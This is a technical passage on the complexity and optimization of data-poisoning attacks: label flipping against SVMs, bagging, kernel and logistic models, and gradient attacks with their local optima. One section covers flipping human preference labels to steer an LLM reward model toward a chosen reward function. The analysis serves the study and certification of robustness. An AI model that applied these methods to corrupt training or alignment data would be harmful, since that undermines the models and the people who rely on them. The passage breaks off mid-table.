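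Approximating the minimum is also hard. According to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a number of disagreements within a factor of $2^{(\log n)^{1-\epsilon}}$ of the minimum, assuming that no algorithm solves NP-hard problems in quasi-polynomial time (time like $n^{\log n}$, slightly more than polynomial). This factor eventually exceeds any constant. The 2017 paper on noisy halfspaces proves that even if some halfspace fits almost all the examples, it is NP-hard to find one that does noticeably better than guessing. This remains true if the algorithm may use a curved boundary described by a polynomial of fixed degree. By the extra-feature argument, no fast method can always find a set of flips within, say, ten times the smallest, unless P equals NP.

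There are easy cases at the edges. If some linear classifier fits all the labels, linear programming finds it, so a computer can quickly check whether $r = 0$. The problem is also easy when there are few features. A linear classifier with $d$ features and an intercept can label $m$ points in at most

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{m-1}{k}$$

different ways. For 2 features and 1,000 examples that is 999,002 labelings, and a computer can try them all. For the census data, with 41 features and 80,136 examples, the bound is about $10^{152}$.

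### The classifier that training returns

$r$ depends only on whether a suitable classifier exists, not on whether training returns it. On the clean triangle, an SVM trained without an intercept and with $C = 3$ returns $w = (-1, -1, -1, 3)$, and the target scores 3. Flipping the labels of vertices 1 and 2 is the best possible attack by the definition of $r$, but retraining then returns $w = (1, 1, -1, 1)$. The attack fails because the target's score drops only to 1, which is still positive.

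Both $(1, 1, -1, 1)$ and the attacker's target, $(3, 3, -1, -1)$, fit the poisoned labels with a margin of at least 1 on every example. SVM training prefers shorter weight vectors, so it favors the first, which has a squared length of 4, compared with 20 for the target.

So $r$ can be smaller or larger than the number of label flips an attacker needs against a real victim. If a victim trained on data with $k$ flipped labels gives the target the attacker's label but gets $e$ of the labels in the poisoned training set wrong, then $r \le k + e$, so $k$ can be less than $r$. This can happen with an SVM that tolerates training errors. $r$ is a lower bound on the number of flips only for victims that fit all their training labels, and a proof that $r$ is hard to compute doesn't by itself show that any particular learner is hard to attack.

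### An integer program is not a proof of hardness

Bagging trains many classifiers on random subsets of the training data and predicts by majority vote. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) study how many test predictions an attacker can change by modifying a limited number of training examples. They assume the worst case, in which modifying an example gives the attacker full control of every classifier whose subset contains it.

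Chen and colleagues claim that this problem is NP-hard. To prove this, they rewrite the problem as a binary integer linear program (a linear program whose variables are all 0 or 1) and point out that such programs are NP-hard in general.

This shows only that the bagging problem is no harder than integer programming. Proving it hard requires a reduction in the other direction, from a problem already known to be hard to the bagging problem. Easy problems can also be written as integer programs. For example, one can find the largest number in a list $a_1, \dots, a_n$ by maximizing $\sum_i a_i x_i$ over 0-or-1 variables $x_i$ with $\sum_i x_i = 1$.

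The claim about bagging is nevertheless true, and other results in the same paper can be used to prove it. Chen and colleagues identify finding the fewest training examples that an attacker must modify to reach more than half of the classifiers as an NP-hard covering problem. If there are two classes and all the classifiers agree on a test point, the attacker can change the prediction exactly when he controls more than half of the votes (leaving ties aside). In that case, the covering problem is the original problem with a single test point.

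A reduction from set cover shows that the problem is hard. Set cover is the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. Suppose the elements are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. The reduction creates one classifier for each element and one training example for each set, and puts each example in the training subset of every classifier whose element belongs to that set. It then adds three classifiers that share no examples with any others. This makes seven classifiers, so a majority is four, and modifying the examples for {1, 2} and {3, 4} reaches exactly four classifiers.

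The attacker could also modify an example that belongs to only one classifier, but each such modification reaches only that classifier. Choosing a set that contains an uncovered element always does at least as well, so the smallest attack corresponds to the smallest set cover. With $u$ elements, the construction needs $u - 1$ extra classifiers.

Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by splitting the test set into small groups and solving each group separately, which gives a weaker guarantee. Some of the difficulty remains, since even a group of one test point can be hard. They also propose hash bagging, which changes the subsets themselves. In its simplest form, each example belongs to exactly one subset, so modifying an example affects at most two subsets (the one it leaves and the one it joins). There is then no covering problem to solve for a single test point.

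### Why convex training keeps the problem in NP

Rewriting a problem as an integer program proves that it is no harder than NP. LabelCert, published by Sabanayagam and colleagues in 2025, does this for an attacker who flips labels to change an SVM's prediction on a test point. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* describes LabelCert as replacing the inner training problem with the conditions that hold exactly at its optimum. This works because SVM training is convex.

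Training an SVM gives each example an influence $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$, and the weights are $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$. An example has influence 0 if its margin is above 1, influence $C$ if its margin is below 1, and any influence from 0 to $C$ if its margin is exactly 1. In the poisoned triangle, five examples have margin exactly 1, and edge 1–2 has margin 3 and influence 0. Listing the flips and each example's case leaves only linear conditions to check. Buchheim's proof for bilevel linear programs uses the same idea, with a list of constraints as the checkable proof.

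The flipped labels alone are also enough as a checkable proof if the damage is easy to compute from the trained model, because a verifier can retrain a convex learner in polynomial time. Both the error rate on a large test set and the loss on a single message meet this condition. Label flipping against a convex learner therefore can't be $\Sigma_2^p$-hard unless NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ are equal.

The argument needs some care about numerical precision. If an SVM's training data are fractions, its optimal weights are fractions as well, with a manageable number of digits, because they solve a system of linear equations once each example's case is known. Logistic regression is different. With one example, feature 1, label $+1$ and a penalty of $w^2/2$, training minimizes

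$$\log(1 + e^{-w}) + \tfrac12 w^2.$$

The minimum is where $w = 1/(1 + e^w)$, at about 0.4011, which is not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients. A computer can calculate this number to any precision, but if the damage is extremely close to the threshold $t$, the computer may need an unreasonable number of digits to tell whether the damage reaches $t$. The usual remedy is to ask only whether some attack does at least $t$ damage or every attack does less than $t - \delta$, for some small tolerance $\delta$. With this tolerance, and a damage measure that changes smoothly with the weights, the problem is in NP for logistic regression too. Error counts jump when a test point's score crosses zero, so if damage is measured by error count, the tolerance has to apply to the scores instead.

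### When sorting is enough

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* proves that greedy flipping is optimal against an SVM with a small $C$, the easy special case mentioned earlier. Its method, ScaLabelCert, also requires two classes and no intercept. Write $Q_{ij}$ for the kernel, a measure of similarity between examples $i$ and $j$ (for an ordinary linear SVM, $Q_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$). The condition on $C$ is

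$$C \cdot \max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le 1.$$

When it holds, every example has influence $\alpha_i = C$, whatever the labels are. SVM training is equivalent to choosing influences between 0 and $C$ to maximize

$$\sum_i \alpha_i - \tfrac12 \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j y_i y_j Q_{ij}.$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $1 - y_i\sum_j \alpha_j y_j Q_{ij}$, or 1 minus the margin of example $i$. The margin is at most $C\sum_j |Q_{ij}|$, which the condition keeps at or below 1. The slope is therefore never negative, so raising any influence never makes the objective worse, and setting every influence to $C$ is optimal. The weights are so small that no example gets past the kink in the hinge loss, which is why all the examples have the same influence on the boundary.

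The SVM's prediction on a test point $t$ is then the sign of $\sum_i y_i Q_{ti}$, and there is no inner problem left to solve. Let $a_i$ be example $i$'s contribution to this sum, signed so that a positive $a_i$ supports the clean prediction, and let $S$ be the total of the $a_i$. Flipping label $i$ turns $a_i$ into $-a_i$, so the total falls by $2a_i$. To change the prediction, the attacker has to flip labels whose contributions add up to more than $S/2$.

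Suppose the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 2 and $-1$, so that $S = 10$ and the flipped labels must contribute more than 5. The largest isn't enough, but the two largest contribute 7 and bring the total down to $-4$, so the answer is two flips. In general, if the $k$ largest contributions are enough and the $k-1$ largest are not, then no other $k-1$ labels can be enough, because their sum is no bigger. Sorting the contributions takes time proportional to $n \log n$. LabelCert, which has to handle any $C$, is practical only for a few hundred training examples, whereas ScaLabelCert runs on the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 image dataset. The problem ScaLabelCert solves is an integer program, with one 0-or-1 variable per label.

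The conditions are restrictive. If all the kernel entries were 1, CIFAR-10 would require a $C$ of at most 0.00002. With $C$ that small, the SVM just compares the test point's total similarity to the examples of each class. The paper reports that its accuracy remains competitive but notes that such a small $C$ may not be the best choice on clean data. An intercept would also break the argument, because it requires that $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. Equal influences satisfy this only when the two classes have the same number of examples, and every label flip changes those numbers.

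The paper presents the result as a certificate for neural networks, using a theorem that an infinitely wide network trained with the hinge loss behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel. With high probability, the outputs of a real network whose narrowest layer has width $m$ differ from the SVM's by an amount on the order of $(\ln m)/\sqrt{m}$, so the certificate is exact only in the infinite-width limit.

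Sorting also works for kernel ridge regression, which fits the labels with squared error and a penalty $\lambda$. It doesn't need a small $C$ here, because for any $\lambda$ the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that don't depend on the labels. But computing the weights involves the kernel matrix of the whole training set, and the paper computes them without splitting the data only for images of 1s and 7s.

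Sorting also works with more than two classes if the attacker accepts any wrong prediction. For each rival class, the attacker computes the fewest flips that lift it above the current winner, then takes the smallest of these numbers. If a third class overtakes both along the way, the prediction has still changed.

The paper calls the problem of forcing one particular class NP-hard but gives only an integer program for it, as Chen and colleagues do for bagging. The claim is correct here too. Suppose the wanted class has a score of $-26$, from four examples that contribute $-5$, $-6$, $-7$ and $-8$, and two rivals each have a score of 12.5, from four examples that contribute 3.125 each. Relabeling the $-5$ example as a rival raises the wanted class by 5 and lowers that rival by 5. With four flips, the attacker has to use all four negative examples, since replacing any of them with a rival's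 small example doesn't move the scores far enough. The wanted class then scores 0, so each rival must lose more than 12.5, out of a total of 26. The attacker must therefore relabel the $-5$ and $-8$ examples as one rival and the $-6$ and $-7$ examples as the other. Finding such an equal split is NP-hard for long lists of large numbers, even when the numbers are all of similar size.

The two-class problem is also hard when some labels cost more to flip than others, because finding the cheapest attack is then a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

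The most important condition is that there is only one target. The triangle shows why, now with one feature for each edge. Each vertex is a training example with label $+1$ and a 1 in the features of its two edges. A balancing example has label $-1$ and a 1 in all three features. Each edge is a test point with a 1 in its own feature. With $C \le \tfrac19$ the condition on $C$ holds, and each test point has a positive score, $C(1 + 1 - 1) = C$. Flipping a vertex's label makes the scores of its two edges negative, and flipping the balancing example's label only raises scores. To change all three predictions, the attacker has to flip the labels of a vertex cover, which takes two flips.

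The same construction works for any graph, so finding the fewest flips that change every prediction on a test set is NP-hard, even against a victim whose training amounts to adding up the examples. Unlike the hardness result for $r$, this one is about the classifier that training returns. The inner problem is trivial, and the difficulty comes from choosing one set of flips that works for many test points.

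### Flipping preference labels

Developers often tune language models with human comparisons. An annotator records which of two outputs is better, and a reward model learns to score outputs to predict these choices. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) studies an annotator who flips some of these labels so that training produces a particular reward function. When the reward model's features are fixed and only its final linear layer is trained, it is a logistic regression on $\phi$, the difference between the two outputs' features.

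In logistic regression, flipping a label shifts the gradient of the training loss by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights are. Let $p$ be the model's predicted probability that the first output is better. If the first output is labeled better, the comparison contributes $-(1-p)\phi$ to the gradient, and if the second is, it contributes $p\phi$, so the two contributions differ by $\phi$. Training returns the attacker's target weights exactly when the gradient at those weights is zero, so the attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to a fixed total.

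That problem is hard with real labels. Suppose there is one feature and three comparisons with $\phi = 3$, 5 and 8, all labeled as preferring the first output, and the attacker wants the trained weight to be exactly 0. At 0 the model predicts every comparison with probability $\tfrac12$, so the gradient is $-8$. Flipping a label adds its $\phi$ to the gradient, so flipping the third label brings the gradient to 0, and training returns 0. If the third comparison has $\phi = 9$ instead, the gradient is $-8.5$, and no subset of 3, 5 and 9 sums to 8.5. Deciding whether the attack is possible amounts to deciding whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard.

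*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) states the general version, which allows the total to miss by a distance $R$, and notes that deciding whether any attack works is NP-hard. It adds that a target policy close to the clean one generally makes the attack easier but doesn't guarantee that it is possible. The paper then assumes that a feasible attack exists and focuses on finding it.

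Kusaka and colleagues make the problem tractable by letting the attacker change the probability of each label by any amount and letting the victim minimize the expected loss. If the size of an attack is the total change in probability, linear programming can then find the smallest attack. In the example with 3, 5 and 9, the attacker lowers the probability that an annotator prefers the first output in the third comparison from 1 to $\tfrac{1}{18}$, a total change of about 0.94. With 18 annotations per comparison, the attacker can do this exactly by flipping 17 of the 18 labels on the third comparison. With a single annotation per comparison, the attack is impossible.

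The linear program is a relaxation of the real problem, so its optimum is a lower bound on the number of flips needed to hit the target exactly. If the original labels are all certain, the program has an optimal solution in which the number of fractionally changed labels is at most the number of features. When comparisons far outnumber features, few labels need rounding, but rounding still makes training miss the target slightly. Kusaka and colleagues use the program to reduce the number of flips in existing attacks while producing the same reward function, and they report the largest reductions when there are few features relative to comparisons.

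Their linear program also takes the target reward function as given. An attacker who only wants the model to behave badly would have to search over targets, which brings back an outer problem. If training changes the features too, several reward functions can fit the labels equally well, and whether the attack succeeds may depend on the starting point and the training algorithm. In that case, Kusaka and colleagues count an attack as successful if training *could* return the target, and the cost with fixed features is then only an upper bound on the minimum cost.

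## Why the attacker's objective is nonconvex, kinked and often flat

The hardness proofs for poisoning mostly concern discrete choices, such as which labels to flip. But a local search can fail even when the attacker adds only one training example, can set its feature to any number, and training has exactly one solution. Two problems small enough to solve by hand show this.

A concave function is convenient to maximize because it is shaped like a single hill, level only at the top. Papers on poisoning call the attacker's problem nonconvex when its objective lacks this shape.

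### Ridge regression with one poisoned example

Suppose the clean training set is a single example with feature 1 and label 1. The attacker adds an example with label $-1$ and a feature $x$ anywhere between $-10$ and 10. The victim fits a line through the origin, predicting $wx$, by ridge regression. Training minimizes

$$(w-1)^2 + (wx+1)^2 + w^2.$$

The second derivative with respect to $w$ is $2(2+x^2)$, which is always positive, so there is exactly one minimum. Setting the first derivative to zero gives $w(2 + x^2) = 1 - x$, or

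$$w(x) = \frac{1-x}{2+x^2}.$$

If the damage is the squared error on the clean example, the value function is

$$V(x) = (w-1)^2 = \left(\frac{x^2+x+1}{x^2+2}\right)^2.$$

Without the attack, $w = \tfrac12$ and the damage is 0.25. The slope of $V$ has the same sign as $2 + 2x - x^2$, which is zero at $x = 1 - \sqrt3 \approx -0.73$ and $x = 1 + \sqrt3 \approx 2.73$. The damage is lowest, 0.10, at $x \approx -0.73$ and highest, 1.40, at $x \approx 2.73$.

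At $x = -2$ the slope is $-\tfrac16$. Gradient ascent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases $V$ fastest, so an attacker who starts there moves left. The damage rises until the search stops at the edge, $x = -10$, with damage of 0.80, a little over half of what is possible. Every start to the left of $-0.73$ ends there too.

At $x = -2$ the clean model already predicts $\tfrac12 \cdot (-2) = -1$, which is the poisoned example's label, so the example changes nothing. Moving it further left pulls $w$ towards 0, because a large negative feature with label $-1$ fits only a small positive weight. A positive feature with label $-1$ fits a negative weight, and at the attacker's optimum $w$ is $-0.18$. At some positions between the two sides the poisoned example helps the victim, so a search that accepts only improvements never crosses them.

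### Hinge loss with one poisoned example

Now let the victim be an SVM without an intercept and with $C = 2$, trained on the same two examples. It minimizes

$$\tfrac12 w^2 + 2\max(0, 1-w) + 2\max(0, 1+wx),$$

and the damage is the hinge loss on the clean example, $\max(0, 1-w)$. The term $\tfrac12 w^2$ again makes the solution unique.

When both examples have a positive loss, the slope of the objective is $w - 2 + 2x$, and setting it to zero gives $w = 2 - 2x$. The clean example's loss is positive if $w < 1$, which means $x > \tfrac12$. The poisoned example's loss is positive if $1 + x(2-2x) > 0$, which for positive $x$ means $x < (1+\sqrt3)/2 \approx 1.37$. The formula therefore holds only between these two values of $x$. Beyond 1.37, the solution stays at the point where the poisoned example's loss just reaches zero, so $w = -1/x$.

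When $x$ is between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, the solution stays at $w = 1$, where the clean example's loss has its kink. The slope of the objective is $2x - 1$ just below $w = 1$ and $2x + 1$ just above it, so moving $w$ either way does not lower it. The same comparison of slopes gives the solution for the other ranges of $x$. In terms of the influences $\alpha_i$, $w$ is the clean example's influence minus $x$ times the poisoned one's.

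| Range of $x$ | Influence of clean example | Influence of poisoned example | $w$ | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below $-1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $-1$ to $-1/\sqrt2$ | 0 | $1/x^2$ | $-1/x$ | 0 |
| $-1/\sqrt2$ to $-\tfrac12$ | 0 | 2 | $-2x$ | 0 |
| $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$ | $1+2x$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $\tfrac12$ to $(1+\sqrt3)/2$ | 2 | 2 | $2-2x$ | $2x-1$ |
| above $(1+\sqrt3)/2$ | 2 | $(2x+1)/x^2$ | $-1/x$ | $1+1/x$ |

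The damage is zero for every $x$ up to $\tfrac12$. It then rises with slope 2 to a peak of $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ and falls with an initial slope of about $-0.54$. The peak is a kink, so the gradient does not exist at the point the attacker wants to find. A gradient search that starts left of $\tfrac12$ never moves, because the gradient there is exactly zero.

The damage stays at zero for three reasons. Below $-1$, the poisoned example has no influence on the model. Between $-1$ and $-\tfrac12$, it only increases $w$, which leaves the hinge loss on the clean example at zero. Between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, the poisoned example has the largest influence an example can have, but $w$ doesn't change because the clean example's influence changes by just enough to cancel the effect.

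### Kinks and flat stretches in larger SVMs

The same mechanism operates in an SVM of any size, where the examples with nonzero influence are the support vectors. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, group training examples by whether their influence is 0, $C$ or in between. As long as no example changes group, the trained model changes smoothly as the poisoned example moves, and they derive a formula for the gradient. When an example changes group, a different formula applies, and the value function can have a kink there. With $n$ examples, there are up to $3^n$ ways to assign them to groups.

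Every term of their gradient is multiplied by the influence of the poisoned example. If that influence is zero (they call such an example a reserve point), the gradient is zero and the attack halts.

These flat regions are large. Adding a training example adds one nonnegative term to the training objective. If the clean model already gives the new example a margin of at least 1, that term is zero at the old minimum, so the old minimum is still the minimum. Placing the example anywhere on the far side of the margin line therefore leaves the model unchanged. For the handwritten digits that Biggio and colleagues attack, which have 784 features, this flat region is half of the feature space.

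SVMs aren't the only learners with this behaviour. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers traffic-system models trained under physical constraints, such as a signal's minimum and maximum green time. With such constraints, the trained solution is often continuous in the data but not differentiable, because a constraint can start or stop binding as the data change.

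### Two ways to shift a class

Local optima also appear when the attacker moves many examples at once. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) attack classifiers with a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. The attacker tries to shrink the average certified radius of one class by moving each of that class's training examples by at most $\epsilon$.

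They solve a case with one feature, two classes of equal size and a linear classifier trained with squared loss. The certified radius of a correctly classified point is its distance to the threshold between the classes, and a misclassified point has radius 0. Under their theorem, if $\epsilon$ is at least the distance between the class averages, two attacks are locally optimal, one shifting every example of the target class left by $\epsilon$ and the other shifting every one right by $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is smaller, the unique best attack moves the target class away from the other class.

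For example, put the target class at $-1$, 0 and 1 and the other class at 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Training puts the threshold at the average of all six points, which is 1, so the radii of the target points are 2, 1 and 0, and their average is 1. Let $\epsilon = 3$. Shifting the target class left by 3 moves the threshold to $-0.5$. Of the original target points, only $-1$ is still on the correct side, with radius 0.5, so the average radius is 0.17. Shifting the class right by 3 instead moves its mean past the other class's mean. The classifier then assigns points to the right of 2.5 to the target class, so it misclassifies all three original points and the average radius is 0.

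A search that starts at the clean data never finds this better attack, because small shifts to the right also move the threshold to the right, and the average radius grows from 1 to nearly 2 before it collapses. Mehra and colleagues start from clean data in their experiments, but they attack neural networks and use an $\epsilon$ too small for a person to notice the changes.

### What "optimal" means in Mei and Zhu

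Mei and Zhu describe their method as identifying the optimal attack. It requires the attacker's choices to be continuous and training to be a convex, regular problem. Like LabelCert, it replaces training with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the minimum. Differentiating these conditions gives the trained model's response to each change in the data. The attack uses this response to take gradient steps, and after each step it moves back inside the permitted set and retrains.

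The resulting attack is valid, and the method computes the correct gradient wherever one exists. But the reformulated problem still contains products of weights and features, and it can have several local optima even under Mei and Zhu's conditions. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) lists linear regression, logistic regression and SVMs as cases with tractable solutions, but for attacks on features, "tractable" can only mean that each step takes little computation.

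A variant of the ridge example meets all their conditions. Let the clean data be $(1, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$, so that training gives $w = \tfrac12$. The attacker may change the feature $-2$ to any $x$, wants $w$ to be $-0.1$, and minimizes

$$\tfrac12 (w + 0.1)^2 + 0.005\,(x+2)^2.$$

This objective has the same form as Mei and Zhu's, with the same weight on effort as in their logistic regression experiment. Its value at the clean data is 0.18. Small gradient steps from there lead left to $x \approx -4.2$, where the objective is 0.091 and $w$ is still positive. The objective is lower at $x = 1$, where it is 0.050.

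For SVMs, the attack problem isn't convex when the attacker changes features and aims for a target weight vector, although Mei and Zhu claim it is. Convexity would rule out bad local optima. Two examples with one feature are enough to show that the problem isn't convex. Let the clean data be $(1, +1)$ and $(-2, -1)$, let the target weight be $-0.5$, and use Mei and Zhu's own settings ($C = 1$, an intercept, and an effort weight of 0.1). If the attacker moves the second example's feature to $x$, the trained weight is $\tfrac23$ at $x = -2$, 1 at $x = 0$ and $-1$ at $x = 2$. The attacker's objective at these positions is 0.68, 1.33 and 0.93. The value at the midpoint, 1.33, is higher than the average of the two ends, 0.80, which is impossible for a convex function.

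The explanation is probably the gradient they use for SVMs, which treats each example's influence as fixed while its features move. The weights are then linear in the features, and the problem is convex. But retraining changes the influences, which in this example are $\tfrac29$ at $x = -2$ and 1 at the other two positions.

In one of their cases, the attack is truly optimal. They use linear regression without a penalty and let the attacker change only the labels, so the trained weights are a linear function of what the attacker controls. Their data are the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The fitted trend is about $-0.1$ days per year, and the attacker wants to flatten it. If effort is the sum of squared changes, a formula gives the best attack, which adds $0.1 \times (\text{year} - 1950)$ days to each record and so changes no record by more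 than 5 days. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters only the final year, by about 172 days.

The other experiments show that the method beats simple baselines. To make a spam filter ignore the word "credit", the attack needed an effort of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word from every message. The method doesn't rule out an attack with an effort below 232. Proving that an attack is near-optimal requires some special structure. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, rewrite a family of NP-hard attacks as maximizing a submodular function, where each additional choice adds less as the attacker makes more choices. Greedy methods have theoretical guarantees for such functions.

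### Smoothing, restarts and starting points

A common remedy for a zero gradient is to replace a kinked loss with a smooth one. In the hinge example, we can replace $\max(0, z)$ with $0.1\log(1 + e^{10z})$, both in training and in the damage. The value function then has a slope almost everywhere, and its only turning points are a minimum near $x = -0.64$ and a peak near 1.46. A search from 0 now climbs to the peak, whereas before it would have been stuck. But a search from $-2$ starts on a slope of about $-0.0001$ and moves left, away from the peak.

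Smoothing also moves the optimum, in this case to 1.46. If the real SVM trains on an example there, the damage is 1.69, slightly less than $\sqrt3$. The lower bound on the worst case is this 1.69, not the damage to the smoothed model.

Attackers also smooth the measure of damage. In both one-dimensional examples the model misclassifies the clean example when $x > 1$ and classifies it correctly when $x < 1$, so the error rate is a step function whose gradient cannot guide the search. Biggio and colleagues maximize hinge loss on a validation set instead, and Mehra and colleagues replace the certified radius with a differentiable approximation. Optimizing the substitute may not raise the error rate. In the ridge example, the local optimum at $x = -10$ more than triples the squared error, but the model still classifies the clean example correctly.

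Smoothing is unnecessary if the only obstacle is a kink. Wang and colleagues use one-sided derivatives, which measure the slope separately in each direction. In their illustration, the attacker maximizes $x + 2|x|$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1, starting at 0. The gradient doesn't exist there, but the damage rises at rate 3 to the right and rate 1 to the left, so the attacker goes right and reaches a value of 3. Starting at $-0.1$, the attacker would have gone left and reached a value of 1. One-sided derivatives also don't help where the objective is flat, because they are all zero there.

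Restarts deal with local optima by running the search from several starting points and keeping the best result. A random start between $-10$ and 10 leads to the wrong end of the ridge example 46% of the time, so five random starts all fail only about 2% of the time. For the hinge example, the figures are 52.5% and 4%.

Restarts work less well as the number of choices grows. If an attacker poisons 20 copies of the ridge example, each with its own feature, clean example and poisoned example, and the objective is their total damage, the copies don't interact during training and each one ends at 0.80 or 1.40. The combined problem has $2^{20}$ (about a million) local optima, and a random start leads to the best one about once in 255,000 tries. An attacker who noticed the structure could solve the copies one at a time, but in real data the poisoned examples affect the same weights and can't be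 separated.

One good starting point can work better than many random ones. Biggio and colleagues copy an example from the class they want the model to get wrong and flip the copy's label. In both one-dimensional examples, the poisoned point then starts at $x = 1$, where the damage is already 1 and following the slope leads to the global optimum. They warn that a point that starts too close to the edge of the class may become a reserve point, and *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) repeats the warning.

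Starting this way, they added one poisoned example to 100 images of two handwritten digits. In the runs they show, the classification error rose from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. They could compare the result with the global optimum only on artificial data with two features, where they computed the damage at every position in a square. On that data, the search found a good local maximum and, with one type of SVM, the point with the highest classification error in the square. The digit images have 784 features, which is too many to compute the damage at every position.

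Searches of this kind usually stop when the damage no longer changes. Biggio and colleagues use this rule, and *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses it for attacks on linear regression. The damage can stop changing at a local optimum or on flat ground, so stopping doesn't show that the search has found the global optimum. In the hinge example, a search that starts at 0 stops after one step and reports zero damage.

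Other attacks do not follow the value function. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, write that gradient-based attacks, including Mei and Zhu's, "often get stuck into bad local optima". Their method takes a target model and repeatedly adds the example on which the current model's loss exceeds the target's by the most, retraining after each addition. For convex losses with suitable regularization, they prove that the trained model approaches the target as the number of added examples grows.

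In the hinge example, with $1-\sqrt3$ as the target weight, this method puts its first example at $x = 10$, so the flat stretch does not stop it. That single example causes damage of only 1.1, because the method's guarantee concerns many examples. The guarantee also does not ensure that the target is a good choice, and Suya and colleagues pick targets with a heuristic. Experiments are needed to measure how much such methods gain over gradient attacks on real data.

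### From one feature to large models

The hand-solved ridge example is enough to show that gradient ascent doesn't always find the best attack, even when training is convex and has a unique solution. Gradient ascent can also stop at the weaker of two local optima when there is more than one clean example. With 100 copies of the clean example, $w = (100-x)/(101+x^2)$, and there are still local optima at both ends of the range, with damage of 0.20 at $x = -10$ and 0.30 at $x = 10$.

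These examples don't show how common such traps are, and giving the attacker more freedom can remove them. Suppose the attacker in the original ridge example may also set the poisoned label $y$ to any number between $-1$ and 1. The trained weight is then $(1+xy)/(2+x^2)$. At the old starting point, $x = -2$ and $y = -1$, the damage now rises fastest if the attacker increases $y$. Gradient ascent raises the label to 1 and settles at $x \approx -2.73$, where the damage reaches its global maximum of 1.40. The point at $x = -10$ is no longer a local optimum, because the attacker can do more damage there by raising the label.

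A large neural network has millions of weights, and an attacker may control thousands of examples, so the attacker's objective could have many more poor local optima or many more ways around them. Training a network is also nonconvex, unlike training an SVM. Networks usually train with a loss that never quite reaches zero, so regions where the attacker's objective is flat for an SVM may be only nearly flat for a network.

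Mehra and colleagues call a direct analysis intractable for nonlinear models, so they test whether the linear result, that poisoning moves the decision boundary towards the target class, also holds for neural networks. For ships in the CIFAR-10 image dataset, poisoning reduced the average change to an image needed to fool the model from 1.75 to 0.13 in one of their settings. This agrees with the linear analysis of how a successful attack moves the boundary, but it doesn't show whether the search stopped at a local optimum.

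## What happens when training has more than one solution

The ridge and hinge examples each had a penalty on large weights, which left exactly one trained model. Without a penalty, fitting a model with more parameters than training examples usually has infinitely many solutions. In a linear model, each training example gives one equation that the weights must satisfy to fit it exactly, so if there are more weights than equations, some combination of weights can change without affecting the fit. Neural networks can typically fit their training data in many ways too. When there are many solutions, the damage of a poisoned set, $V(D) = F(w_D)$, has no definite value until some rule picks one of them.

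The smallest case has two weights and one training example, with features $(1, 1)$ and target 1. The model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and training minimizes the squared error. Every pair with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits the example perfectly. Suppose the attacker cares about a test point with features $(1, 0)$ and target 1. The model predicts $w_1$ there, so the damage is $(w_1 - 1)^2$.

Under the pessimistic convention, which breaks ties against the attacker, the weights are $(1, 0)$ and the damage is 0. The solution with the smallest norm is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, with damage 0.25. Under the optimistic convention the damage is unbounded, because $(-1000, 1001)$ and far more extreme weights also fit the training example.

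This dataset contains no poison, yet an attacker who uses the optimistic convention could claim unlimited damage. The clean data therefore have to be evaluated under the same convention before any damage is attributed to an attack. Gupta and colleagues' count of label flips is optimistic in this sense, which helps explain why their attacks often failed against real victims.

### A poisoned example that shrinks to zero

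Now let the attacker add an example with features $(\epsilon, 0)$ and target $-1$, where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. If $\epsilon$ is positive, there are two equations for two weights, and the only perfect fit is $w_1 = -1/\epsilon$ and $w_2 = 1 + 1/\epsilon$. The damage is

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^2,$$

and all three rules agree on it. If $\epsilon = 0$, the model predicts 0 for the poisoned example whatever its weights are. The example adds a constant to the training loss, the whole line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ is optimal again, and the minimum-norm solution has damage 0.25.

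So the damage grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks toward zero, but nearly all of it disappears when $\epsilon$ is exactly zero. This means that no best attack exists, and there is no finite worst case for a certificate to bound. If the features are pixel intensities in steps of $1/255$, the best attack uses $\epsilon = 1/255$, but its damage of 65,536 mostly reflects how the data are rounded.

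A ridge penalty removes the problem. If training also pays $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, the solution is unique for every $\epsilon$, and

$$w_1 = \frac{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} - \epsilon}{\epsilon^2 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}}.$$

| Rule | $\epsilon = 0$ | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
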